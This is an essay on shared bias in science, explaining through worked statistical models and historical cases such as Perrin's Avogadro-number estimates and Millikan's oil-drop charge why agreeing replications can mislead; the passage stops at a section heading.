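# Shared Bias in Science: When Replication and Converging Methods Mislead, and When Agreement Is Meaningful

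## What replication and converging methods are each meant to rule out

Scientists seldom accept a surprising result from one study. They wait for another team to repeat the work, and they look for a different method that leads to the same answer. Both habits assume that a mistake is unlikely to happen the same way twice, which is often true. But two studies can also agree because they share a faulty instrument or a mistaken assumption, and then the later study adds far less evidence than it appears to.

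A kitchen example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Ten people take turns to weigh one bag of flour on an old spring scale. The bag weighs exactly 1,000 grams, but the scale reads 3 percent too heavy, so the needle settles near 1,030. The readings also wander by about 5 grams from person to person, because people put the bag down differently and look at the needle from different angles. The wandering is random error: it varies unpredictably between measurements, and averaging shrinks it. The extra 30 grams are a bias, or systematic error, which pushes results in one direction and does not shrink with more data of the same kind. As a sum:

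reading = true weight + bias + random error

Averaging n readings divides the typical random error by the square root of n but leaves the bias unchanged. The average's typical random error is about 1.6 grams with ten people and about 0.16 grams with a thousand. The thousand people would be extremely sure of 1,030 grams. Their readings have a shared bias because a single source, the scale, throws them all off.

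Medical researchers meet the same problem when they pool clinical trials. In *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for systematic reviews, Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017) distinguish bias from imprecision by imagining the same study repeated many times. If the study is biased, the repeats reach the wrong answer on average, whereas if it is only imprecise, they scatter around the right one. Pooling invalid trials can therefore yield a narrow confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) around the wrong effect. Higgins and colleagues tell reviewers to check every trial for bias even when the results all agree, since all the trials may be flawed. They also point out that the same design flaw can inflate the result of one trial and deflate that of another, so trials that share a flaw do not always err in the same direction.

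### What repetition can exclude

A direct replication is a new study that repeats an earlier one's method on new data. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a changed procedure or measure. FORRT's *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*, a guide for researchers, reports no consensus on terms across fields. The definition in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) covers both kinds because it requires only that studies of the same question, each with its own data, get consistent results.

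Direct replication is good at catching problems specific to one occasion or laboratory. If the first person had misread the needle, invented a number or been unlucky, the other nine would not have got 1,030 too. Chance, mistakes and fraud are common enough to make this a demanding test. Among the replication projects that the National Academies list, a team at the drug company Amgen confirmed 11 percent of 53 "landmark" cancer studies, and a large collaboration in psychology obtained significant results in 36 percent of its repeats, compared with 97 percent in the original papers. These studies were not a random sample, so the figures cannot be generalized to science as a whole, but they show that attempts to replicate a finding can fail.

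A successful replication leaves the scale unexamined. The philosopher Norton (2015), in *Replicability of Experiment*, denies that any general rule of inference connects successful replication with truth. On his account, how strongly a repeat supports a result depends on the background facts of the case. In the kitchen, the important fact is that everybody used the same scale. A reply, *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, grants that replication is no general rule but argues that it can still help justify a result. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both can accept that ten readings gave the group good reason to stop worrying about a misread needle.

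Changing the procedure can reveal errors that repeating it would miss, but whether it does depends on the fault. Suppose someone splits the flour into two halves, weighs each on the old scale and adds the results. If the scale reads 3 percent heavy, each half reads 515 grams and the total is 1,030 again. If the scale instead adds a fixed 30 grams to every load, the total is 1,060, and the change exposes the error. The person weighing the flour does not know in advance which fault the scale has, and so cannot know whether the new procedure could have detected it.

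A better check is to weigh the flour by another method, such as on a balance against brass weights. Convergence is agreement between results from different methods. Checking for it can reveal faults peculiar to one method, particularly artefacts, which are results produced by the method rather than by the thing under study. If the balance and the spring scale both gave 1,030, a stretched spring would be an unlikely explanation for the reading.

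Suppose that instead of a balance the group buys an electronic scale and adjusts it to match the old one before using it. It too gives 1,030. Because the two scales work differently inside, comparing them would reveal a needle that stuck or a spring that slipped after the adjustment. The comparison can't reveal the 30-gram error, because the adjustment copied that error to the new scale. Laboratories have good practical reasons for calibrating this way. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) cites the philosopher William Bechtel's observation that researchers often calibrate new techniques to existing ones, and concludes that their agreement is then not independent.

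Triangulation means deliberately using several methods whose main biases have unrelated sources, to avoid this problem. Philosophers call a result robust if it persists when the means of detecting it vary. Stegenga defines a hypothesis as robust when several techniques with independent background assumptions support it. By that standard, even close agreement between the two scales does not make their result robust.

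### Perrin and the argument from coincidence

This reasoning is an argument from coincidence, which Coko illustrates in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* with the usual example of witnesses. If several witnesses tell the same story, and nobody coached or bribed them and they did not copy from one another, the event very probably happened, because they would be unlikely to invent the same story separately. Unrelated methods would likewise be unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer.

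Philosophers' favourite scientific example is the work of the French physicist Jean Perrin between about 1908 and 1913. The dispute at the time was an old one. Perrin described it in his Nobel lecture, available on the Nobel Prize's *Jean Baptiste Perrin* page: either matter is continuous all the way down, or it consists of minute grains with empty gaps between them. Nobody could see the grains. If they existed, however, there had to be a definite number of them in a mole, the amount of a substance whose mass in grams equals its molecular weight. This is Avogadro's number, and Perrin compared thirteen ways of calculating it, some from his own experiments on Brownian motion (the ceaseless jitter of microscopic particles in a liquid) and others from physicists working on quite different things. Eight of the thirteen, with the values he gave in 1913:

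| Phenomenon | What the calculation starts from | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | Internal friction, which depends on how far molecules travel between collisions | 6.2 |
| Grains in an emulsion | How quickly the grains thin out with height | 6.83 |
| Critical opalescence | Cloudiness of a fluid near the point where liquid and vapour become alike | 7.5 |
| Blue of the sky | How strongly air scatters sunlight | 6.0 (marked as doubtful) |
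| Black-body radiation | How the glow of a furnace divides among colours | 6.4 |
| Charged droplets | The smallest electric charge, set against the charge on a mole of ions | 6.8 |
| Helium from radioactive decay | Particles counted, set against gas collected | 6.4 |
| Decay of radium | Particles counted, set against the fraction of atoms lost per second | 7.1 |

The helium method estimates Avogadro's number by counting the atoms in a measured volume of gas. A gram of radium, without its decay products, emits about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles a second, and each becomes a helium atom. A year's emission is 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms, which form 39 cubic millimetres of gas. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, roughly 574,000 times as much, so it contains 6.2 × 10²³ atoms. Marie Curie and André Debierne did the same with polonium and obtained 6.5 × 10²³, and Perrin listed 6.4 × 10²³.

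None of this has any obvious connection with the colour of the sky or the friction of a gas. There was also no prior reason to expect a number in this region. Coko reports Perrin's remark that, as far as anyone could tell beforehand, the quantity measured in his first emulsion experiments might have come out anywhere from zero to infinity. If there were no molecules, it would be very strange for all thirteen calculations to come out between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³.

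The agreement was better evidence that molecules exist than for their exact number. Softbites' *Putting the controversy over atomic-molecular theory to rest* gives today's value as 6.02 × 10²³, which is at the bottom edge of Perrin's range. His thirteen values average 6.6 × 10²³, about a tenth too high, and eleven of them are too high. Some of the excess may be luck, because these measurements are difficult. Softbites also describes a 2006 repeat of one Brownian experiment, which produced 8.2, 6.4 and 5.7 × 10²³ with particles of three sizes. But if the thirteen errors were unrelated, so many of them would rarely be in the same direction.

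### Objections to the argument

The routes had a good deal in common, which is one reason for caution. In *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Chen and Hricko examine the equations behind Perrin's own experiments. The emulsion method extends the laws of ideal gases to visible grains, and two others use Einstein's theory of Brownian motion, which comes from the kinetic theory (the theory that heat is the motion of molecules). Chen and Hricko argue that Perrin needed these theories to get a number at all, so the number cannot confirm them. It does support the more modest claim that matter consists of separate, countable particles. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen grants even less. As Coko summarises his view, Perrin only gave an important quantity in the kinetic theory an empirical basis, and did not establish that molecules exist.

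Coko defends the stronger argument. The calculations relied on different auxiliary assumptions, about friction in one case and radiation or radioactivity in another, and flawed assumptions would be very unlikely to lead to the same number. The agreement therefore supports the assumptions as well as the result. This seems a good answer wherever the assumptions really did differ. The only assumption all the calculations shared was that matter is made of molecules, and it is unusual because if it were false, there would be no Avogadro's number to agree on. If they had also shared a false assumption about, say, the size of the grains, they could still have agreed on a wrong number. In a book on the case, Smith and Seth discuss later doubts about whether Perrin's experiments reached the molecular realm at all, and defend the experiments as model examples of using theory to measure an inaccessible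 quantity.

Some of the values also share data. Four of the thirteen come from radioactivity, and all four are proportional to the number of alpha particles per second, so a count 5 percent too high would have raised each of them by 5 percent. Physicists had reason to trust the count, since the result of Rutherford and Geiger's electrical method matched the number of flashes on a phosphorescent screen, but the four values are not entirely independent.

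Robert Hudson, another philosopher, doubts that convergence had much to do with it. As Chen and Hricko explain his view, Perrin trusted the emulsion value most and used it to calibrate the rest, checking whether Einstein's formulas reproduced a number he already had. This view fits Perrin's account of his later experiments quite well, but it fits the work of other physicists much less well. Coko lists the values available at the end of 1908, in units of 10²³: 4.3 to 9.6 from the charge of the electron, 6.1 and 7.7 from black-body radiation, 6.2 to 7.7 from radioactivity, and Perrin's 7.05. Perrin noted that, luckily, most of these teams had worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, so they had no chance to adjust their figures towards his.

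Stegenga raises a more general worry, that agreement is easier to see in retrospect because historians and philosophers select episodes that ended in success. He argues that evidence from several methods usually conflicts while the work is going on, so a philosophy built on cases like Perrin's makes convergence look more common than it is. Coko's history provides a partial reply because it includes the conflict. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed Brownian particles and concluded that Einstein's formula did not apply to them. Perrin at first suspected the formula too, and changed his mind only when measurements on grains of known size gave the expected number. Perrin did not ignore the conflicting result, but Henri's measurements are not among the thirteen, so a reader who saw only the final table would not know about the disagreement. I think the reply defends Perrin's case but doesn't answer Stegenga's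 claim about how typical it is.

Perrin's case is persuasive because an error in the viscosity of a gas can't affect a count of alpha particles. Most repeated studies lack this independence. In 2018 the psychologist Marcus Munafò and the epidemiologist George Davey Smith warned that if replications copy a study's skewed design, the findings will be consistently wrong. EASE's *Triangulation*, a short digest of their article, reports that several studies estimate that only around 40 percent of published findings replicate reliably, and that the natural response is to call for more replication. Munafò and Davey Smith thought this would not be enough. They recommended approaching one question in several ways, each with its own unrelated assumptions, strengths and weaknesses, because results that agree across such approaches are less likely to be artefacts.

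That advice assumes that researchers can tell whether their methods' weaknesses are unrelated. The people in the kitchen could not. Their ten readings agreed with each other and with the electronic scale, so they couldn't see from the readings that 30 grams were missing. How can anyone tell whether a common error lies behind results that agree?

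## How much agreement is worth when studies share errors

Researchers can calculate how much agreement between studies is worth if they can say roughly how large a shared error might be, even if they don't know whether there is one. The calculation differs between measurements, which researchers average, and yes-or-no results, where they count how many studies agree.

### Averages

Suppose that n laboratories measure the same quantity by the same method. As in the kitchen, they all share one bias, and each has its own random error, of typical size s. The bias is one fixed number, but nobody knows it, so the most anyone can do is judge how large it might be, perhaps from how far out similar methods have turned out to be in the past. Let b be its typical size, with either direction equally likely. Statisticians work with the squares of these sizes, called variances, because the variances of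 unrelated errors add up. Averaging divides the variance of the random part by n, so:

variance of the average = b² + s²/n

If s = 10 and b = 3, a single study has a variance of 100 + 9 = 109. Nearly all of that is random error, so a researcher might reasonably ignore the bias. With 100 studies, the random part shrinks to 1 but the bias still contributes 9, for a total of 10.

How many independent studies would do as well? In a fully independent set, every study has its own bias as well as its own random error, as if each laboratory had built its method from scratch. The average of m such studies has a variance of 109/m, which comes to 10 when m is 10.9. The 100 studies are therefore worth about 11 independent ones. This is their effective number: the number of fully independent studies that would be as informative as the set with shared errors. The general formula uses the correlation between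 the errors of any two studies, written ρ (rho), which is the fraction of a single study's variance that comes from the bias:

ρ = b²/(b² + s²)

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every study counts in full, and if ρ is 1, any number of studies count as one. In the example, ρ is 9/109, or about 0.083. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so these studies together are never worth more than about 12 independent ones.

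| Studies | Typical error of the average | Typical error if one forgets the bias | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 25 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.0 |
| No limit | 3.0 | 0 | 12.1 |

The first ten studies are worth nearly six independent ones, and the next ninety add only about five more. Someone who forgot the bias would think the estimate kept improving all the way down the table, and after 100 studies would report a 95 percent confidence interval reaching about 2 units either side of the average. If the errors are normally distributed, that interval contains the true value only 46 percent of the time. After 1,000 studies, the interval is much narrower and contains the true value only 16 percent of the time.

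A shared bias can be small compared with the random error of one study and still dominate the error in the average of many. In the kitchen example, the bias is larger than the random error even in a single reading. If spring scales of that make are typically out by 30 grams, and repeated readings vary by about 5 grams, then ρ is 0.97 and no number of readings, whether from ten people or a thousand, is worth more than 1.03 independent ones.

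Adding a second method with an unrelated bias can make the average much more accurate. Suppose the second method's bias is also typically 3 units and its random error 10. If the laboratories divide their studies equally between the two methods, the biases partly cancel, and the variance of the average becomes b²/2 + s²/n. Twelve studies by each method give 4.5 + 4.2 = 8.7. With one method alone, the variance can never fall below 9, so these 24 studies give a more accurate average than any number of studies by a single method.

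The formula requires a value for b, which researchers can't estimate from the studies alone because the bias shifts every result by the same amount and so doesn't affect the differences between them. Researchers can estimate s very accurately from the scatter among 100 results, but to estimate b they have to compare the results with something outside the set. Close agreement between studies is therefore evidence that the random errors are small, but people easily mistake it for evidence that the total error is small.

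### Yes-or-no results

In a 1981 essay on robustness, the philosopher William Wimsatt gave a simple argument for using several independent methods to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug works or whether a particle exists. If each of n methods has a probability p of going wrong, and their failures are unrelated, the probability that they all go wrong together is pⁿ. Five methods that each fail one time in five will all fail together one time in 3,125, so none of them has to be very good. This calculation quantifies the argument from coincidence that philosophers found in Perrin's work.

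Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are unrelated. If a single cause makes all five methods fail and is present one time in five, they all fail together one time in five. Often some failures are separate and some are shared. The probability of a joint failure then drops quickly at first as methods are added, but levels off at the probability of the shared cause.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from cryptography. Encryption programs need very large prime numbers, and many check candidates with the Rabin-Miller test. A number that isn't prime passes one round at most a quarter of the time, so programmers repeat the test. The probability that such a number passes 64 rounds is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

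This calculation assumes that the computer works correctly. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in the machine's memory, and if that changes the wrong part of the program, every number will pass every round. Gunn and colleagues put the probability of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that has been in memory for a month. By the 21st round, the test is already less likely to be wrong by chance than because of this fault, so the remaining 43 rounds barely reduce the risk of error. The true risk is more than 2⁸⁰ times the stated one. The remedy is memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, because repeating the test on the faulty machine doesn't help.

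Scientific instruments and research teams fail much more often than this, and in more ways. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) offers a simple model of a source that may be biased. A source is anything that gives an answer, such as a laboratory, an instrument or a set of data. With probability r the source is sound, and its answer is always correct. Otherwise it is stuck, meaning that it gives the same answer whatever the truth is. That answer is yes with probability a. Claveau's examples of stuck sources are researchers who rework their data until they get the answer they want, and an animal whose biology differs from ours in a way that matters to the drug being tested.

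Suppose a source is sound with probability r = 0.7, and an unsound source is stuck on yes with probability a = 0.5. If the hypothesis is true, a yes can come from a sound source (probability 0.7) or from one stuck on yes (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), for a total of 0.85. If the hypothesis is false, a yes can come only from a source stuck on yes, with probability 0.15. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, we multiply the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio. Someone who began with even odds should now think the hypothesis 85 percent probable.

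How much a second yes adds depends on how independent its source is of the first. Claveau calls two sources reliability independent if learning that one is wrong does not make it more likely that the other is. A second yes from such a source multiplies the odds by another 5.7 and brings the probability to 97 percent. But two sources can also share everything, as when an economist runs the same correlation twice on the same data. Then either both are sound or both answer yes regardless of the truth. The second answer is bound to match the first, so it carries no information, and the probability stays at 85 percent even after ten such answers. Ten independent yeses would have made the odds about 34 million to one.

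The kitchen scale reads 3 percent too high, but it still reads higher for heavier bags, and anyone who knew about the error could correct for it. That makes it different from a stuck source. Claveau's model leaves out this kind of miscalibration because it covers only sources whose answers are worthless when they fail. The formula for averages is a better guide to the scale than the stuck-source model, which fits results that would have come out the same way regardless of the truth.

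### When more agreement lowers confidence

In practice people seldom know whether their sources share a fault. They may think the sources are probably independent and allow some chance that they are not. Suppose the chance that all of them are in one state (all sound, all stuck on yes or all stuck on no) is 10 percent, and that otherwise they are fully independent. With r = 0.7, a = 0.5 and even odds at the start, unanimous answers have this effect:

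| Unanimous yes answers | Probability that the hypothesis is true | Probability that all the sources share one state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.954 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.973 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.946 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.889 | 74% |
| No limit | 0.850 | 100% |

Confidence in the hypothesis rises with the first four yeses and then falls. Even when the hypothesis is true, each independent source has a 15 percent chance of being stuck on no, so ten of them would all agree only about one time in five. Sources that share a state always agree. A long run of yeses is therefore evidence that the sources are not independent, and once that is nearly certain, the whole run is no stronger evidence than a single yes.

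In this model, one dissenting result can greatly strengthen the case for the majority answer. If nine sources support the hypothesis and one contradicts it, they can't share a fault, so they must be independent, and the odds in favor of the hypothesis are over a million to one. That figure is unrealistic because the model assumes that sources with a shared fault never disagree. Real studies with a common bias still have random errors, so sometimes one of them disagrees by chance.

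Gunn and colleagues allow for this in their main example, a police line-up. They took their error rates from an experiment in which people watched a staged crime and then tried to identify the culprit. When the culprit was in the line-up, witnesses picked him 52 percent of the time. When he was absent, 80 percent of them still picked somebody. Gunn and colleagues assume that these choices fall evenly on the six people present, so an innocent suspect has a 13 percent chance of being chosen. One identification therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by about 3.9. They then suppose that a small proportion of line-ups are badly run, for example because only the suspect fits the description, and that in these each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. They also assume that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, that a bad line-up is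 bad for every witness, and that the witnesses are otherwise independent.

If 1 line-up in 100 is bad, the probability of guilt peaks at 94 percent with three unanimous witnesses. It drops to 59 percent with ten and 52 percent with thirteen, which is almost the even chance it started from. Even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is bad, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three.

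The same assumptions show what disagreement is worth. With 1 line-up in 100 bad and ten witnesses, the probability of guilt is:

| Witnesses who pick the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.59 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.82 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.97 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.995 |

Witnesses at a fair line-up are right only about half the time, so seven out of ten is a good result, and ten out of ten would happen by luck in about one line-up in 700. In a bad line-up, ten out of ten happens about one time in three. A unanimous result is therefore such strong evidence of a bad line-up that it is little evidence about the suspect.

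Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant they unanimously found guilty. The Talmud's explanation is that the court must adjourn overnight in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favour. Gunn and colleagues model the court with error rates estimated for modern juries and conclude that the rule has a sound statistical basis. They admit that judges talk to one another, so the verdicts were not independent. Their curves show that the rule could make sense under plausible assumptions, but not that it worked.

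Unanimous agreement should lower confidence only if a shared fault produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. In the line-up example, witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time if the line-up is biased, but recognise the culprit only 52 percent of the time if it is fair. If they recognised him 95 percent of the time at a fair line-up, unanimous identifications would keep strengthening the case against him. Similarly, close agreement among ten good thermometers in one bath of water is expected and gives no cause for suspicion. But ten small trials of a treatment with a modest effect should sometimes disagree, so unanimity among them is a reason to look for a common cause.

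How far confidence falls also depends on the kind of shared fault. In the line-up it falls back to 50 percent, because picks from a bad line-up are worthless as evidence. In the table of sources it falls back only to 85 percent, because sources that share one state are probably all sound. Gunn and colleagues describe a third pattern, in which a shared fault weakens the evidence without destroying it. Confidence then rises, falls as the fault becomes apparent, and eventually rises again as the weak evidence accumulates. Enough repeats will overcome a fault of this kind, though the number needed may be impractical.

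### Whether two instruments are always better than one

Two positive results from a single instrument sometimes support a hypothesis more than two positive results from separate instruments of the same quality. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann showed this in 2002 in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. Their result means that the variety-of-evidence thesis can fail. This thesis holds that, other things being equal, a set of results supports a hypothesis more strongly the more varied the results are. Scientists routinely act on it, and philosophers long treated it as a truism.

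In their model, an unreliable instrument gives a random answer each time, whereas in Claveau's it always gives the same one. Here a is the probability that any one of these random answers is a yes. Take an instrument that is unlikely to be reliable, with r = 0.1 and a = 0.2. If the hypothesis is false, two yeses from this instrument must both be random, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the hypothesis is true, the instrument may also be reliable, which adds 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.136/0.036, or 3.8. With one yes from each of two independent instruments, each yes has a probability of 0.28 if the hypothesis is true and 0.18 if it is false, so the ratio for the pair is (0.28/0.18)², or only 2.4.

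Two yeses from one instrument support the hypothesis more than one yes from each of two instruments, because the repeated answer also tests the instrument. An instrument in this example rarely gives a yes when it is answering at random, so two in a row suggest that it is reliable. Starting from even odds on the hypothesis, the probability that the single instrument is reliable rises from 10 percent to 58 percent. With two instruments, each has given only one yes, and the probability that at least one is reliable is 42 percent. The probability of the hypothesis is 100 percent if a reliable instrument has given a yes and 50 percent otherwise, which averages out to 79 percent with one instrument and 71 percent with two.

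Bovens and Hartmann find that repeating a test with a single instrument gives stronger support than using different instruments whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half. This can't happen if the instruments are more likely than not to be reliable, because the repeat then has too little doubt to remove. It happens when people distrust the instruments and the instruments seldom give a positive result by chance.

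Claveau objects that few scientific errors behave like this. Suppose an economist calculates a correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment across several countries, but a third factor is responsible for it. Running the calculation again will give the same misleading number rather than a new one at random. His other example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 appeared to show particles called neutrinos travelling faster than light. Claveau argues that if the team had rerun the identical experiment and obtained the same speed, physicists would have been unmoved, because they suspected a hidden bias that the rerun would have shared. In the random model, by contrast, ten yeses in a row from the doubtful instrument would put the odds on the hypothesis above a million to one.

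If the unreliable instrument is stuck instead of guessing, the surprising result disappears. A second yes from the same instrument adds nothing, so the likelihood ratio stays at 0.28/0.18, or 1.6. Two independent instruments still give 2.4. Claveau proves that when unreliable sources are stuck, two independent sources always give stronger evidence than two that share everything, as long as there is some chance that they are sound.

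The two results are compatible because repetition can expose the guessing instrument's random error but not the stuck instrument's bias. Bovens and Hartmann's calculation is correct, and it applies to someone who suspects a loose wire or a careless observer and sensibly repeats the measurement before paying for a second instrument. It gives no reason to keep repeating the measurement once that person suspects a bias.

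### Where variety can still fail

Both models make the extreme assumption that a source is either perfect or worthless. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, use milder assumptions. Their good source makes random errors. Their biased source gives a yes more often than the good one, whether or not the hypothesis is true. But it doesn't always give a yes, and its answers still depend partly on the truth. Variety can fail in this model too, but in a smaller range of cases than in the earlier models.

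*Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes's summary of the work, uses the example of a medical trial that may be biased towards its sponsor. If an honest trial endorses a useless drug 5 percent of the time and a working drug 80 percent of the time, a positive result from it has a likelihood ratio of 16. On their rule, two positive trials from one source are stronger evidence than two from separate sources only if a positive result from the sponsored trial has a higher likelihood ratio than one from the honest trial. If the sponsored trial always endorses a working drug, it must therefore endorse useless drugs less than 6.25 percent of the time.

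People rarely worry about a sponsored trial that good, and even then, using one source instead of two gains little. Suppose each source has an even chance of being sponsored. If a sponsored trial is positive for 5.5 percent of useless drugs, two positive trials have a likelihood ratio of 297 when they come from one source and 294 when they come from two. If it is positive for 30 percent of useless drugs, the ratios are 18 for one source and 26 for two. Osimani and Landes conclude that using different sources gives stronger evidence in most realistic cases, where biased sources are very biased.

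Sources can also share some of their faults but not all. OPERA and a rival experiment called ICARUS, for example, used different detectors but the same particle beam. Claveau extended his model to cover this kind of partial independence and found that making the sources more independent could sometimes lower confidence, though only if each had less than an 18 percent chance of being sound. He took this mainly as a warning against using very weak sources.

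Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced the trouble to Claveau's formula for partial independence, which can produce negative probabilities. For instance, if a source has a 2.5 percent chance of being sound and is very likely to be stuck on yes, one probability can be about minus 0.03 percent. Landes proposes a simpler, linear measure that runs from fully shared to fully independent. For two sources, this means assuming that they are independent with some probability and otherwise share one state, as in the table of unanimous answers above. With this measure, greater independence always helps in Claveau's model. In the other two models, a partial increase in independence does harm only where a complete one would.

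This is compatible with the falling numbers in that table. Landes compares sets of the same size and finds that greater independence is better, whereas the table adds answers while keeping the suspicion of sharing at 10 percent. Ten unanimous answers can be less convincing than four, although ten from independent sources would be far more convincing than either.

There remains a kind of variety that has little to do with the instrument. Researchers can test a hypothesis through one of its consequences or through several, and one would expect several to be better. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, show that this can fail even with fairly trustworthy sources. Suppose a disease produces antibody A in 33 percent of patients and in 1 percent of healthy people, and does the same with antibody B, independently. A laboratory machine has a 75 percent chance of being sound and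 about an 8 percent chance of being stuck on positive (otherwise it is stuck on negative). The patient is as likely as not to have the disease, and the machine finds antibody A, which raises the probability to 79 percent. What would a second positive result add? Claveau and Grenier work out the two cases with a single machine, and their formulas also give the figures for a second, independent machine:

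| Second positive result | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Same machine, antibody A again | 0.79 |
| Same machine, antibody B | 0.67 |
| Second machine, antibody A | 0.94 |
| Second machine, antibody B | 0.93 |

Finding antibody B with the same machine lowers the probability of disease from 79 to 67 percent. Only about one patient in nine has both antibodies, so two positives are surprising even if the patient is ill. A machine stuck on positive would always produce them, and the probability that it is stuck rises from 39 percent after the first result to 67 percent after the second. Repeating the test for antibody A would not lower the probability of disease, because the repeat adds no new information.

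Testing a different consequence instead of the same one can do worse in this way only if the consequence is better at ruling the hypothesis in than at ruling it out. An antibody is like this when few patients have it and almost no healthy people do. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which most were of this type. When they compared one consequence with two over every combination of values their model allows, two were worse in 28 percent of the combinations for a single source and in 18 percent for independent sources. These percentages are not estimates of how often this happens in real research, because nobody knows how common each combination is. Landes's objection does not apply to these comparisons, because they involve only complete sharing and complete independence. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is a useful rule of thumb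 with exceptions.

Their exceptions here concern variety in what the researcher tests. When they compare one source with two fully independent ones and hold everything else fixed, the independent sources always give stronger support. In the antibody example, the probability that the patient is healthy after the first positive result is 21 percent, and in more than nine-tenths of the cases where the patient is healthy, the machine is stuck. A stuck machine could also explain a positive result for a second antibody measured on it, but a positive result from a second machine makes that explanation much less likely.

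## Replications that repeat an error in the instrument, the inputs or the samples

Laboratories rely heavily on earlier work. A team looks up constants that others have measured, keeps using equipment that has worked before, and prepares its samples by a published recipe. This saves years of work and usually does no harm, but a fault in any of these can carry over from one study to the next.

Replications can repeat an error when they all use the same incorrect constant. If ten laboratories each multiply their own reading by a published constant that is 1 percent too low, all ten results will be 1 percent too low, even if the laboratories built different instruments. The error is hard to find because none of the laboratories made it, and they all treat the constant as a known number.

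When a replication repeats an error in the apparatus, the source is usually equipment the team did not change. A team may repeat an experiment with half the equipment replaced while the faulty part is in the other half. A common procedure for preparing and reading samples can spread a fault more widely, since any laboratory that buys the same machine and follows the published steps will get the same false signal.

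### The electron's charge and the viscosity of air

APS Physics' *Landmarks—Millikan Measures the Electron's Charge* describes how the American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil. He and his student Harvey Fletcher sprayed a fine mist of clock oil into a chamber, and single drops fell through a pinhole into the space between two metal plates. X-rays ionised the air there, so the drops picked up charges. The two men timed a drop through a telescope as it fell, then switched on a voltage that pulled it back up and timed it again.

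The drops were about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and Millikan had to calculate their size from the speed of their fall. A falling drop soon reaches a steady speed, at which the drag of the air balances its weight. When the voltage pulls it upwards, the electric force has to balance the weight and the drag together. As equations:

falling: (4/3)πa³ρg = 6πηav₁

rising: qE = 6πηa(v₁ + v₂)

Here a is the radius of the drop, ρ the density of the oil (less that of the air), g the acceleration of gravity, v₁ and v₂ the speeds down and up, E the strength of the electric field and q the charge. The remaining symbol, η (eta), is the viscosity of air, its resistance to flow. The first equation gives the radius, and putting the radius into the second gives the charge:

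a = √(9ηv₁/2ρg)

q = 6πη × √(9ηv₁/2ρg) × (v₁ + v₂)/E

The viscosity, η, appears twice in the formula for the charge, once directly and once under a square root, so the charge is proportional to η to the power 1.5. If the value used for η is 0.4 percent too low, the calculated radius is 0.2 percent too low and the charge 0.6 percent too low. Millikan also corrected the drag law for very small drops, but that doesn't change this dependence.

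In 1913 Millikan gave the electron's charge as 1.592 ± 0.003, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulomb. Today's value is 1.602, so he was wrong by more than three times his stated uncertainty. AIP's *Robert Andrews Millikan* attributes most of the error to a "plausible but wrong" value for the viscosity of air. According to an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* history of the physical constants, reproduced by NIST, the American standards institute, the viscosity value rested almost entirely on a measurement by one of Millikan's students, who had made a subtle experimental mistake.

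Timing more drops would not have corrected the error, because Millikan used the same formula and the same viscosity for every drop. The error therefore has little to do with the long argument over whether he discarded measurements that didn't suit him. According to APS Physics, the physicist David Goodstein defends Millikan and thinks he left out drops whose observations were incomplete.

Millikan's other conclusion, that charge comes in whole units, still held. A wrong viscosity multiplies every charge by the same factor. A shared bias of this kind makes absolute values wrong but doesn't change their ratios, so a drop with three units still seems to carry three times as much charge as a drop with one.

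Millikan's error also affected other constants. NIST's history describes two quite different ways of measuring the ratio of Planck's constant to the electron's charge, h/e. One, which Millikan first reported in 1916, uses the light that knocks electrons out of a metal. The other, from 1921, uses the shortest X-ray wavelength that a beam of electrons can produce. To get Planck's constant from either, physicists had to multiply the ratio by e. With Millikan's e, both methods would give a constant 0.6 percent too low, so their agreement would not have revealed the error. Avogadro's number, calculated by dividing the charge on a mole of ions by e, comes out too high with Millikan's figure, at 6.06 × 10²³ instead of 6.02 × 10²³.

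### A route with no air in it

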